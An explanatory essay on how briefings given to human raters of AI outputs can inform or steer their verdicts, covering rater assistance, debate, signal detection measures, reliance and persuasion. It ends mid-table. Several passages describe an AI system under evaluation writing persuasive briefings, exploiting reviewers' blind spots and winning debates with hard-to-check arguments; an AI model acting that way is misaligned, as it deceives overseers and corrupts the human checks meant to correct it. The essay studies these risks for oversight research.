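# Briefing Human Evaluators Without Steering Their Verdicts

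## Why evaluators are briefed and what a briefing contains

Companies that build AI systems depend on human evaluators to judge what those systems produce, such as whether an answer is true or which of two replies is better. The judgment an evaluator records is called a verdict. Much of what evaluators judge now lies outside their knowledge, so researchers often give them something to read first. A briefing is everything an evaluator receives besides the output itself, including the instructions and any evidence, explanation or recommendation. It can help evaluators notice what they would otherwise miss, but it can also push them towards a verdict, whether or not that verdict is right.

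*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample of what raters, evaluators who label or score outputs, saw in experiments at Google DeepMind. The rater must decide whether a sentence in an AI's answer about nutrition is accurate. The sentence claims that strawberries are a source of vitamin C and that the amount is a significant portion of the recommended daily value. A blue box above it contains an AI-generated fact-check. The box first lists the two claims, each with a short summary of the evidence and a predicted verdict of "Accurate". It then gives an overall verdict, also "Accurate", and a confidence score of 95%, followed by three quotations from the web and a list of the searches that found them. The reasoning on the second claim is that adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day and 100 g of strawberries provides 58.8 mg, so strawberries are a good source.

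A hurried rater who reads only the AI's summary can answer within seconds, but will miss a reason for doubt in the quotations. The 58.8 mg figure comes from a US Department of Agriculture database, but another of the three quotations, from a scientific article on berries, gives a range of 5 to 50 mg per 100 g and describes the content as highly variable. At the bottom of that range, 100 g of strawberries supplies an eighth of an adult's daily need. The summary cites this article in support of the first claim but omits its range from the second. The sentence may still deserve the label "Accurate", since "significant" has no fixed threshold.

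### What the verdicts are for, and why they fail

Developers train AI systems on human verdicts. In the most common method, people compare pairs of outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which output they will prefer, and the developers then adjust the AI so that its outputs score well with the reward model. Developers also use verdicts to test finished systems. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, points out that human judgments enter at every stage, from the choice of training data to the auditing of systems already in use. The strawberry page also depended on human judgments. Human raters wrote worked examples of fact-checking, from which a version of Google's Gemini model learned to produce such pages, and the same raters compared pages side by side to train a reward model. Other, specially trained raters supplied the ground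 truth, the correct verdicts against which the experimenters scored everyone else. Three of these raters labelled each sentence, and the experimenters used the majority label.

A wrong verdict becomes part of what the next system learns. Random errors tend to cancel out over many verdicts, but when evaluators share a blind spot, collecting more verdicts only repeats the resulting errors. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, treats these systematic errors as a weak point of human oversight. Its paper *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* explores protocols that could tolerate a limited share of wrong human answers, even when it is unknown which ones are wrong.

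*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives four reasons why people answer such questions wrongly. People have cognitive and ethical biases, and tend to answer from quick intuition. They may also lack the relevant knowledge. Whether an injury amounts to malpractice, for example, can depend on both medicine and law, and some questions draw on more fields than any one person knows. Some problems, such as designing the best transit system for a city, need more computation than a person can do. Finally, the correct answer sometimes depends on the practices of a particular community, so an outsider can't work it out alone.

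The most direct reason to brief evaluators is that they may lack the knowledge to judge what they are shown. According to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), crowd workers do well at simple image labelling and at sorting text by sentiment, but cannot reliably judge an analysis of a geopolitical crisis or the clinical soundness of health advice. They still give verdicts on such work, but base them on what they can see, which is often style. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that preferences are a poor substitute for good oversight, noting that users prefer fluent, agreeable and confident outputs even when those qualities make them less vigilant. An AI trained on such verdicts can drift towards answers that sound right but contain errors no one spots. Irving and Askell stress that this requires no intention to deceive, because a system trained on human approval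 may have no notion of truth apart from what people say is best.

### Ways of helping an evaluator

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot easily judge alone. Ordinary training assumes that people can more or less tell good behaviour from bad. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024) explained that these methods are for the point at which a model becomes more capable than its supervisors. Researchers at Google DeepMind now prefer the term "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also suggest supervising a large number of outputs.

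Rater assistance gives the evaluator an AI helper that points out flaws or does part of the checking. The strawberry page is an example. Researchers can test it with what Bridgers called a sandwich, in which the raters know less than the assistant and the assistant is less reliable than expert fact-checkers. They then check whether the raters and assistant together can come close to the experts.

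A critique is an AI-written list of faults in the output being evaluated. A critique of the strawberry sentence might list only one fault, that the sentence doesn't account for the wide variation in strawberries' vitamin C content.

In consultancy, one AI makes the best case it can to the evaluator for a single answer, such as "Accurate", or "Inaccurate" if the experimenters assign it that side. Researchers mostly use consultancy as a comparison for debate, in which two AIs argue for opposed answers and the evaluator, here called a judge, decides who wins. Debate is a zero-sum game, so each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes. In Irving and Askell's example, the debaters argue over where the judge should go on holiday, with one proposing Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska side objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali side replies that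 an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can assess both points but might not have thought of either. The hope behind debate is that when both sides argue well, the most convincing argument is also the most truthful.

### The parts of a briefing

All of these methods give evaluators text to read before they reach a verdict. The text can have six components, but few briefings contain all of them.

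| Part | In the strawberry case | Who may write it |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions and criteria | The labels on offer, and the rule that a sentence is accurate only if every claim in it is | The organisation running the evaluation |
| Subject background | The adult requirement of 40 mg a day, without which no figure for strawberries means much | A subject expert, a reference work or an AI |
| Description of the system being judged | A chatbot wrote the sentence, and chatbots sometimes produce false statements | The system's developer or the organisers |
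| Evidence on the item | Three quotations and a list of search results | Outside authors write the words; the AI, or a human researcher, selects them |
| Reasoning | The two claims, each with a summary of the evidence | The AI assistant, a debater or a human expert |
| Suggested verdict with a confidence score | "Accurate", 95% | The AI assistant or an earlier rater |

Instructions can affect raters' verdicts even when they look neutral. Jain and colleagues told raters that a claim is accurate if no reputable evidence contradicts it, and that an opinion or recommendation is accurate if it is reasonable and widely held. A rater will worry about the range of 5 to 50 mg if they read "a significant portion" as a measurable claim, but not if they read it as a widely held opinion. Instructions can also tell raters how to treat an AI assistant. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts rated teaching videos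 first blind and then with AI scores in view. The researchers warned them that "the assistant can be wrong—verify, don't copy", but did not reveal that some of the scores were deliberate errors.

The confidence score needs more explanation than it usually gets. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checker 50 times on the same sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the majority verdict of the rest. The score is the share of those remaining results that agree with the majority, so it measures consistency, and a model that made the same mistake every time would score 100%. High scores did go with high accuracy in this experiment, so the researchers could reasonably tell raters to treat the score as the chance that the verdict was right, but they tested only one model on one set of sentences.

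### Why the author matters

The sentences in the Google DeepMind study came from the company's Gemini chatbot, and the fact-checker was a Gemini model with further training. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI systems that share weights, data and training processes may make the same errors more often than different people do. A checker that has learned the same misconception as the writer may search for it, find a page that repeats it and report that the evidence agrees. Requiring verbatim quotation gives some protection because it stops the checker from inventing a source, but the checker can still choose sources badly or summarise only the convenient one.

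The same paper identifies a second problem, which would remain even if the checker came from another company. Training that rewards human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they are least likely to catch. This pressure could be intense for the AI agents the paper discusses, which carry out safety research. A mild version of it affected the strawberry page. The experimenters had an average of about 33 usable fact-checks for each sentence. They chose among those that agreed with the majority verdict and displayed the one that the reward model scored highest. Raters therefore saw the fact-check that other people would probably have liked best, which was not necessarily the one whose weaknesses were easiest to find.

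The conflict is sharpest when the system under evaluation writes the briefing, because it then supplies both the answer and the grounds for marking it. Even an honest system will tend to repeat its answer's errors in the briefing, and a system that had learned to seek high marks would have a reason to write persuasively. A developer who describes its own system to evaluators may also prefer a flattering description, and an organiser who wants quick, uniform labels may prefer a briefing that decides the verdict for them.

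### Guessing and repeating

A rater who does not know how much vitamin C strawberries contain must look it up or guess, but a rater who has been given a briefing may simply repeat what it says. Suppose unaided raters are right about seven sentences in ten and the fact-checker is right about nine in ten. If the raters copy its verdict every time, their accuracy rises to nine in ten, but their verdicts add no information to the fact-checker's labels, and they miss every error that the human check was meant to catch. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar risk, that a rater "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which could cancel the benefit of having a person there.

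Adding more raters does not solve this either. A majority vote helps when raters are right more often than not and err independently. If they have all read the same misleading summary in a briefing, their errors are no longer independent. The briefing can lead many of them to make the same mistake, so a hundred votes may be little better than one.

Raters can also fail in the opposite direction, by distrusting the page and ignoring it when it is right. The organisers need a briefing that helps raters accept a correct conclusion and reject a wrong one. This is at least sometimes possible. Jain and colleagues found that quotations and search results alone improved verdicts when the fact-checker was right and did not worsen them when it was wrong, while the fuller pages misled raters.

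### What Irving and Askell asked of social scientists

Irving and Askell, then at OpenAI, argued in 2019 that whether people can judge well enough was an empirical question about people, and that machine-learning researchers lacked the training to answer it. AI systems of the time could not debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed having two people, one honest and one lying, debate before a human judge. Such an experiment could test whether the honest strategy wins for a given task and judge.

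They put seven questions to social scientists:

1. How well do people judge with no training?
2. Can researchers tell good judges from bad ones?
3. Does skill in judging carry over from one subject to another?
4. Can training improve it?
5. Which kinds of question do people answer best?
6. Would restrictions on the debaters make debates easier to judge?
7. Do groups judge better than individuals?

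The fifth and sixth questions are effectively about briefings, though Irving and Askell don't call them that. They suggest that phrasing a problem in frequencies may reduce known biases in reasoning about probability. They also suggest that people might judge calm, factual statements better than emotional ones, but say the reverse could be true.

In one of their own informal trials, two people who knew theoretical computer science debated whether two classes of computational problem, P and BPP, are probably equal. The layperson judging the debate misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The honest debater could not see the misunderstanding and so never corrected it. In a second debate, on quantum computing, the experimenters let the judge ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it picked the honest side. Two debates prove little, but the first failed because the judge lacked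 background knowledge that good arguments on the disputed point would not have supplied.

Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify a judge's existing tendencies. It would correct the errors of a judge who drops a bias once someone points it out, but if the judge welcomes whatever confirms the bias, a debater's best strategy is to reinforce it. They suspected that a threshold of ability separates the two outcomes, but they presented the idea as intuition and did not know which side of the threshold most people fall on. They also acknowledged that the human experts in their method may be unpractised liars, so an honest debater's victory over one is weak evidence of what would happen against a machine that lies fluently.

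### How the UK AI Security Institute now states the problem

Much of this programme survives in UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda, which cites the 2019 paper as its inspiration and sets out the problem more formally under "systematic human error". An AI model produces text, code or actions. Each output has a true quality that someone could in principle establish, even if it isn't immediately apparent. Developers train the model on the preferences of human raters, who know less about the task than the model does. Other AI systems, also less expert than the model, may advise the raters. The problem is how this process can still produce a model whose outputs are good, given the many ways raters can make mistakes.

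UK AISI calls this a problem of mechanism design, where the aim is to arrange imperfect judgments so that they produce a sound result. In its agenda, the institute asks whether it helps to give more weight to confident raters, pool verdicts, let raters confer first or allow them more time. It also asks whether people with AI assistance ignore it or follow it slavishly, compared with the best possible use of it given its accuracy. That question applies directly to the strawberry page. Heavy reliance is sensible when an assistant is very accurate and a mistake when it is poor, so counting how often raters agree with the page doesn't show whether their reliance is sensible.

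Assuming that true quality can be known makes the problem tractable but also narrows it. The assumption suits code, which either runs or does not, and most factual sentences. It is less suited to the questions Irving and Askell had in mind when they wrote that correctness may be local to a community.

A second heading in the agenda covers trials of oversight methods with human participants. Earlier experiments at OpenAI had found that dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or by building arguments whose flaws were too hard to locate, and UK AISI wants researchers to test the proposed remedies on people. It also asks how much small changes in the input alter the result. Oversight methods depend on stability, but UK AISI knows of no earlier work that measures it with people involved. On the strawberry page, for example, a researcher could move the range of 5 to 50 mg from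 the quotation at the bottom into the summary at the top. Every fact on the page would stay the same, but some raters would probably change their verdict.

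## The difference between informing and steering

A briefing has to change some verdicts to be useful. Suppose moving the range of 5 to 50 mg to the top of the strawberry page changes some raters' verdicts. This alone would not show which version of the page was at fault. Raters who had skimmed past the range may judge better once they notice it, or they may give it too much weight because it now comes first.

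Steering therefore needs a narrower definition. A briefing steers evaluators when it moves their verdicts in one direction by more than the information in it warrants. This leaves open how much movement a piece of information does warrant. A neutral briefing might be one that leaves the average verdict unchanged, one that gives each side equal space, one whose author has no intent to persuade, or one that helps evaluators tell correct outputs from incorrect ones without making them unduly ready to accept or reject. The four definitions disagree about cases like these:

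- An AI answer says that a bridge opened in 1934, and the briefing includes a photograph of the opening-day plaque, which is dated 1932.
- The strawberry summary gives the figure of 58.8 mg and omits the range of 5 to 50 mg. Both come from real sources.
- A researcher writing the background mistakenly copies 58.8 mg as 5.88 mg.
- The organisers tell raters, truthfully, that 75% of the chatbot's sentences are accurate.

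### Average verdicts, equal space and good intentions

The average verdict is easy to measure, but it is an unreliable test of whether a briefing is neutral. The test compares the share of outputs that evaluators accept with and without the briefing, and the briefing passes if the share stays the same. The plaque fails because nearly everyone who sees it will mark the answer "Inaccurate", as they should. Averaging over many outputs helps a little, since decisive facts will favour acceptance in some cases and rejection in others. But the 75% figure still fails if raters had been accepting only half of the sentences, even though it gives them a good reason to accept more. Harmful briefings can also pass. If a set of selective summaries leads raters to accept ten false sentences and reject ten true ones, the average does not change, and copying errors can cancel out in the same way.

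Equal space works badly when the evidence is lopsided. The plaque leaves no serious case for 1934, so an author who must fill the other column has to pad it with weak points, which readers may mistake for real doubt. The strawberry summary could pass an equal-space test by adding one trivial objection for each supporting fact while still leaving out the range. The copying error would also pass, because a text's length doesn't determine whether its figures are right. Balancing the 75% figure with the statement that 25% of the sentences are inaccurate only repeats the same fact. Standards for medical decision aids, which help patients choose between treatments, call for a fuller kind of balance.

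A definition by intent seems closer to the ordinary meaning of steering, but it makes neutrality depend on who supplied the words. The plaque would be neutral if a librarian supplied it but biased if it came from a rival company that wanted the answer marked wrong. The 75% figure would also be biased if the chatbot's developer supplied it in the hope of better marks. Yet the researcher who wrote 5.88 mg meant no harm and still misled everyone who trusted the number, and the omission on the strawberry page may also have been unintentional.

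Experimental evidence also suggests that intent makes little difference to the effect. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 AI models to judge answers to questions about images. With no explanation attached, the models rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. A plain justification, written without any instruction to be persuasive, lowered that rate by 12.7 percentage points. Arguments built on 41 deliberate persuasion techniques lowered it by 12.5 points. People may respond differently to rhetoric than AI models do. Still, an author's motives are more useful for guessing which side a briefing's omissions will favor than for deciding whether the briefing has steered anyone.

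### Discrimination and criterion

The remaining definition requires measuring both discrimination, which is how well an evaluator tells correct outputs from incorrect ones, and the criterion, which is the evaluator's general leaning towards accepting or rejecting. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each output gives the evaluator an impression of how sound it is, and that the evaluator accepts any output whose impression passes a threshold. Correct outputs make a better impression on average, but the two groups overlap. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains that discrimination (d′) is the distance between the two groups' averages in units of their spread, and the criterion (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

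Both measures come from a pair of acceptance rates. H is the share of correct outputs that the evaluator accepts, and F is the share of incorrect outputs that the evaluator accepts:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A rater who accepts 69% of correct sentences and 31% of incorrect ones has a d′ of about 1 and a c of 0. A colleague who accepts 84% and 50% also has a d′ of about 1, but his c is −0.5. He tells the sentences apart about as well as she does, but he is readier to accept them. A positive c means a leaning towards rejection, and a d′ of 0 means that the rater cannot tell the two kinds of sentence apart. When someone accepts all or none of a group, z becomes infinite. To correct for this, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*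 (2026) recommends adding one half to the number of acceptances and one to the number of outputs.

Researchers who track only one of the two rates can mistake a shift in criterion for learning. Bad News is an online game meant to protect players against misinformation by having them spread it. Early evaluations found that players rated fake headlines as less reliable after playing. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes a later re-analysis that separated discrimination from response bias, another name for the criterion. In all but two cases, the game had made players more suspicious of all headlines, including true ones, without improving their ability to tell true from false. One exception was a study in India that had used different headlines before and after the game. When Seabrooke and colleagues gave 150 Indian participants the same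 two sets of headlines and varied which set came first, they found no significant change in either measure.

A change in the criterion, c, does not show what caused it. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* points out that players may have raised their threshold, or the headlines may have come to seem less true to them. Likewise, a one-sided explanation might lower an evaluator's threshold or make every answer look better supported. Either effect would produce the same numbers, but the two might call for different remedies.

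### When the criterion should move

This definition handles the plaque well because, over a large set of outputs, decisive facts raise H and lower F, which raises d′. The measurement needs a large set with both correct and incorrect outputs, and it can't be applied to a single verdict on one bridge. Copying errors lower d′, but if they fall evenly in both directions, c stays roughly the same, so the briefing misinforms evaluators without steering them. Summaries that always leave out the evidence against an output tend to raise both H and F, which lowers c.

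The 75% figure is the hardest case, because it ought to change c and cannot change d′. It tells a rater nothing about which sentences are wrong, but it does tell the rater how much benefit of the doubt a typical sentence deserves. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the standard formula for the best threshold when the task is to catch errors. Turned round to describe accepting outputs, and with right verdicts counting for nothing beyond the mistakes they avoid, it becomes:

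best c = ln(β) / d′

β = (share of outputs that are incorrect / share that are correct) × (cost of accepting an incorrect output / cost of rejecting a correct one)

For a rater with a d′ of 1 who treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, β is 1 and the best c is 0 if half the sentences are accurate. If 75% are accurate, β is one third and the best c is about −1.1. The rater would then judge 69% of the sentences correctly with c at 0 and 78% with c at −1.1. The truthful statement can therefore raise accuracy by nine percentage points without changing discrimination, so a rule that forbade any shift in criterion would throw away useful information.

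How far the criterion should move also depends on the stakes. If accepting a false sentence does three times as much harm as rejecting a true one, the two parts of β cancel and the best c returns to 0. The shift also depends on what raters believed beforehand. Raters who had assumed the chatbot was right 90% of the time should become stricter when they learn that the figure is 75%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* defines over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict.

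A suggested verdict on a particular output is also information. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that a person working with an alarm should replace the overall chance of a signal with the chance given that the alarm has or has not sounded. The person then has two thresholds, a lenient one after an alert and a strict one after silence. A rater with a good fact-checker should similarly lean towards accepting the sentences it labels "Accurate" and towards rejecting the others. Across all the sentences, this appears mainly as better discrimination, because the rater is lenient mostly towards sentences that are accurate.

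### An experiment with exam answers

An experiment with five kinds of briefing shows why both measures matter. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people who had finished high school to judge AI answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew some mathematics, physics and chemistry but mostly could not solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers, four of them correct, and earned a fixed payment plus 25 cents per correct verdict. Each condition had 25 participants.

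One group saw only the question and the answer. A second also saw the long reasoning trace that the model, DeepSeek R1, generated before answering, and a third saw a summary of that trace. A fourth read a one-sided explanation, which another model wrote afterwards to argue that the answer was correct. The fifth read a two-sided explanation of why the answer might be correct and why it might not.

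| What participants saw | H | F | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.609 | 0.533 | 53.8% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 0.750 | 0.584 | 58.3% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Reasoning trace | 0.760 | 0.552 | 60.4% | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| Summary of the trace | 0.646 | 0.520 | 56.2% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| Two-sided explanation | 0.677 | 0.469 | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

The last two columns are new calculations, not figures published by Palod and colleagues. H is the recall they report. F follows from recall and precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct), assuming each group judged equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. The paper also lists slightly different acceptance rates, which give the same pattern.

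Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The calculation supports only part of this. Traces and two-sided explanations produced the same accuracy and nearly the same d′. Compared with the answer-only group, people who read traces accepted about 15 more of every 100 correct answers and 2 more of every 100 incorrect ones. People who read two-sided explanations accepted about 7 more correct answers and 6 fewer incorrect ones. On these figures, traces informed people about as well as two-sided explanations did, but also made them more willing to accept answers.

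That extra readiness was unwarranted, because half the answers were wrong and every mistake cost the same 25 cents, so the best criterion was 0. The answer-only group was already a little lenient, and the traces moved people further from 0, while the two-sided explanations left the criterion almost unchanged. The shift reduced accuracy only slightly. With the same d′ and a criterion of 0, people who read traces would have been right about 61% of the time instead of 60%. But they would have accepted about 39% of the wrong answers instead of 55%, which would matter to an organisation that employs people to catch errors.

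Cai and colleagues found that overall accuracy hid a similar change in their AI judges. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, while rejection of wrong answers fell by more than twelve. Explanations lowered the judges' criterion for accepting an answer by about 0.4 and had no clear effect on discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. "Persuasive but not informative" is therefore a fair description of the explanations' effect on those AI judges, and it fits them better than it fits the people who read traces.

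All of these differences between groups of people are uncertain, because each group gave fewer than 200 verdicts. If all verdicts were independent, the 95% interval for the gain in d′ from traces would run from about −0.1 to 0.9, and the interval for the change in c from about −0.5 to just above 0. Verdicts by the same person are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The experiment can't establish that two-sided explanations beat traces, or that either beats no explanation, so the case for arguing both sides needs support from other experiments.

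Participants were poor judges of which briefings worked. In 83% of cases with one-sided explanations, which a different model had written after the fact, they said the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of cases with traces. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found a trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but they were right less often when they found it helpful (56% versus 67%). *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly reports that explanations of an AI's predictions appeared to make people rely on the predictions more but did not improve their average accuracy, and that fewer people outperformed the AI when the explanations were persuasive.

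### Relying too much and too little

Criterion and discrimination describe how evaluators respond to outputs, but much of the research on AI advice is about how people respond to a briefing that may itself be wrong. Over-reliance means following the briefing when it is wrong, and so doing worse than without it, while under-reliance means failing to use the briefing when it is right.

Researchers measure over-reliance on advice in different ways. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. In ten of them, any final verdict that agreed with wrong advice counted as over-reliance, even if the person would have made the same mistake alone. Another ten compared the final verdict with one the person gave before seeing the advice. By that measure, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out, people over-rely when they abandon a correct first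 verdict to follow wrong advice. The opposite failure is keeping a wrong first verdict despite correct advice.

Comparing evaluators' final verdicts with their first ones is a better way to judge a briefing, because it identifies the mistakes that the briefing caused. But this requires evaluators to commit to a verdict before they read the briefing. If evaluators see the briefing from the start, experimenters can only compare their results with those of a separate group who worked without it.

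Even then, a sensible policy may sometimes lead a rater to follow bad advice. In the earlier example, the rater is right about seven sentences in ten and the fact-checker about nine in ten. Suppose that their errors are independent. A rater who always copies the fact-checker will get 7 verdicts in every 100 wrong that they would have got right alone, and 27 right that they would have got wrong. Someone who counted only the 7 would recommend relying on the fact-checker less, which might well reduce accuracy.

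Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, avoid this problem by judging the policy as a whole. They define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. They compare it with the reliance of an ideally rational person who has the same information and knows how often the AI and the human are right. One kind of loss comes from siding with the AI too often or too rarely overall. Another, called discrimination loss, comes from siding with it on the wrong occasions, which can happen even when someone relies on it as often as they should.

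The ideal reader also gives "warranted" a precise but demanding meaning. Guo and colleagues note that an explanation adds nothing for a perfectly rational person who already has the question and the AI's recommendation, because they could work out everything in it themselves. Real evaluators have limited time and knowledge, so an explanation that points them to the faulty step may help a great deal. It therefore makes sense to use the ideal reader to define how much reliance is warranted, and to test with real people whether an explanation improves their discrimination.

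Under-reliance can be the larger problem. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI correctly contradicted a person's first judgment, people adopted its advice only 34% of the time. When it wrongly contradicted them, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Berger and colleagues apply d′ and c to the advice itself, so H is the share of correct advice that people follow and F is the share of incorrect advice they follow. The pooled rates of 34% and 20% give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, which is a marked leaning towards ignoring the AI. Yet the AI was right in roughly three out of five of these disagreements, so the best criterion would have leaned towards accepting its advice. A briefing that made these people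 more willing to accept advice would have shifted their criterion and improved their verdicts.

### Steering with true statements

A sender who never says anything false can still raise the rate of favourable verdicts, even when the evaluator is perfectly rational and knows what the sender wants. Kamenica and Gentzkow show this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants convictions regardless of guilt. He can choose how to investigate, including which forensic tests to run and what to ask witnesses, but he must report the result honestly.

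In a simple example, a judge tries 100 defendants, 30 of whom are guilty. With no investigation, she acquits them all because each is more likely innocent than guilty. If the prosecutor investigated perfectly, the judge would convict only the 30 who are guilty. He gets more convictions from a less precise investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each defendant it implicates has a 30 in 60 chance of being guilty, which is just enough to convict. (Implicating 29 innocent defendants instead of 30 would avoid the tie.) The judge therefore convicts 60 defendants, even though she knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty.

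The judge gains nothing from this evidence. She is right about 70 defendants, 30 guilty and 40 innocent, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone. Her average belief hasn't changed either. She now thinks that 60 defendants each have a 50% chance of being guilty and that 40 have no chance, which averages to the 30% she started with. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the average must stay the same for any rational reader and any investigation. The number of convictions can still change because the judge must either convict or acquit. Her suspicion of 40 defendants falls from 30% to zero, but this doesn't hurt the prosecutor, because the judge would have acquitted them anyway.

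The prosecutor's advantage therefore depends partly on the form of the verdict. If the judge reported a probability of guilt for each defendant, her average report would be 30% whatever he chose to investigate. An organisation that asked evaluators for probabilities, rather than a choice between "Accurate" and "Inaccurate", would prevent a sender from shifting the average verdict this way, provided the evaluators understood how the sender had selected the evidence.

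The example also exposes a gap in defining neutrality by discrimination and criterion. The briefing lets the judge partly separate the guilty from the innocent, which she could not do before, and the reported result justifies her greater readiness to convict. By that standard the briefing is neutral, although the prosecutor designed it to produce as many convictions as possible. Its fault appears only in comparison with the perfect investigation, which would have given her 100 correct verdicts. A test of neutrality therefore has to compare a briefing with the fuller one its author could have supplied, as well as with no briefing. The strawberry summary fails the first comparison because its own quotations contained the missing range.

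The prosecutor succeeds only if he commits to reporting whatever the investigation finds. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) considers the same courtroom when he can say anything he likes. He would then claim guilt in every case, so the judge ignores him and acquits everyone. Formal commitment is not always necessary, however. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2025) show that a sender who can withhold results may do just as well if the sender can always run at least one test and the receiver has a fallback response that the sender never prefers, as acquittal is for the prosecutor.

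Like the committed prosecutor, the experimenters behind the strawberry page followed a fixed rule, using the reward model's scores to choose which fact-check to show raters. A rational rater who knew this rule could allow for it, but one who did not would reasonably treat the page as a typical fact-check and give it more weight than it deserved.

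## Whether any wording is neutral

An author who writes only true statements still has to choose how to word them. "Nine of the ten sources support the claim" and "One of the ten sources does not support the claim" give the same count, but a rater who reads the second may be slower to accept the claim. This would be a framing effect, a change in judgment caused by describing the same facts differently. If every wording has such an effect, even an honest author may be unable to write a neutral briefing.

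Two briefings can give "the same facts" in two senses. They can be logically equivalent, meaning each is true exactly when the other is, as with "90% of patients survive" and "10% of patients die". They can also draw on the same evidence but emphasize different parts of it. The strawberry summary, for example, gave 58.8 mg and left out the range of 5 to 50 mg. People who read different parts of the evidence have different information, so it isn't surprising when their verdicts differ. It is less obvious why anyone should react differently to logically equivalent descriptions.

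### Two classic experiments

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Of these students, 72% chose Program A. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under Program C, while Program D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose Program C, although its outcome is the same as Program A's.

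Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people weigh risks. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and each further life gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 200 people for certain therefore feels better than a one-third chance of saving 600, so people avoid the gamble. They take it when the outcomes are described as deaths, because losing 400 people for certain feels worse than a two-thirds chance of losing 600. However, the two versions may not be strictly equivalent. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and a reader could take it to mean at least 200.

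McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Some read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the treatment, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five years, compared with 100, 77 and 22 for radiation. Others read the matching numbers of deaths, which were 10, 32 and 66 for surgery and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation.

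*Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) reports that 75% of people who read about survival chose surgery, compared with 58% of those who read about deaths. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) reports a larger gap, 82% against 56%, among 583 respondents. In that study, the effect was no smaller among experienced physicians or statistically trained business students than among patients.

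### How large the effect is

Macchi and Zulato say framing effects are generally robust, but that earlier reviews found large differences between research designs and subject areas. Their own experiments show that a detail can matter a lot. They first repeated the lung cancer study with 150 students in Milan and found a far larger effect than the original study had. They also asked the students to explain their choices, and several who had read about deaths complained that the arithmetic was wrong. The figures for surgery were running totals, so the 32 deaths after one year included the 10 during treatment. The students had added 10, 32 and 66 to get 108 deaths among 100 patients. The same mistake gives 101 for radiation, which makes radiation look safer in the long run, although surgery leaves more people alive after five years.

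Macchi and Zulato then rewrote the deaths as separate counts: 10 die during treatment, 22 more by the end of the first year and 34 more by the end of the fifth. In a second experiment, with 180 students, some read the original running totals and others read the separate counts.

| Experiment | Option counted | Positive wording | Negative wording | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease programmes, 1981 | Certain outcome | 72% | 22% | 50 |
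| Lung cancer, 1982 | Surgery | 75% | 58% | 17 |
| Lung cancer, Milan, running totals | Surgery | 81.3% | 20.0% | 61 |
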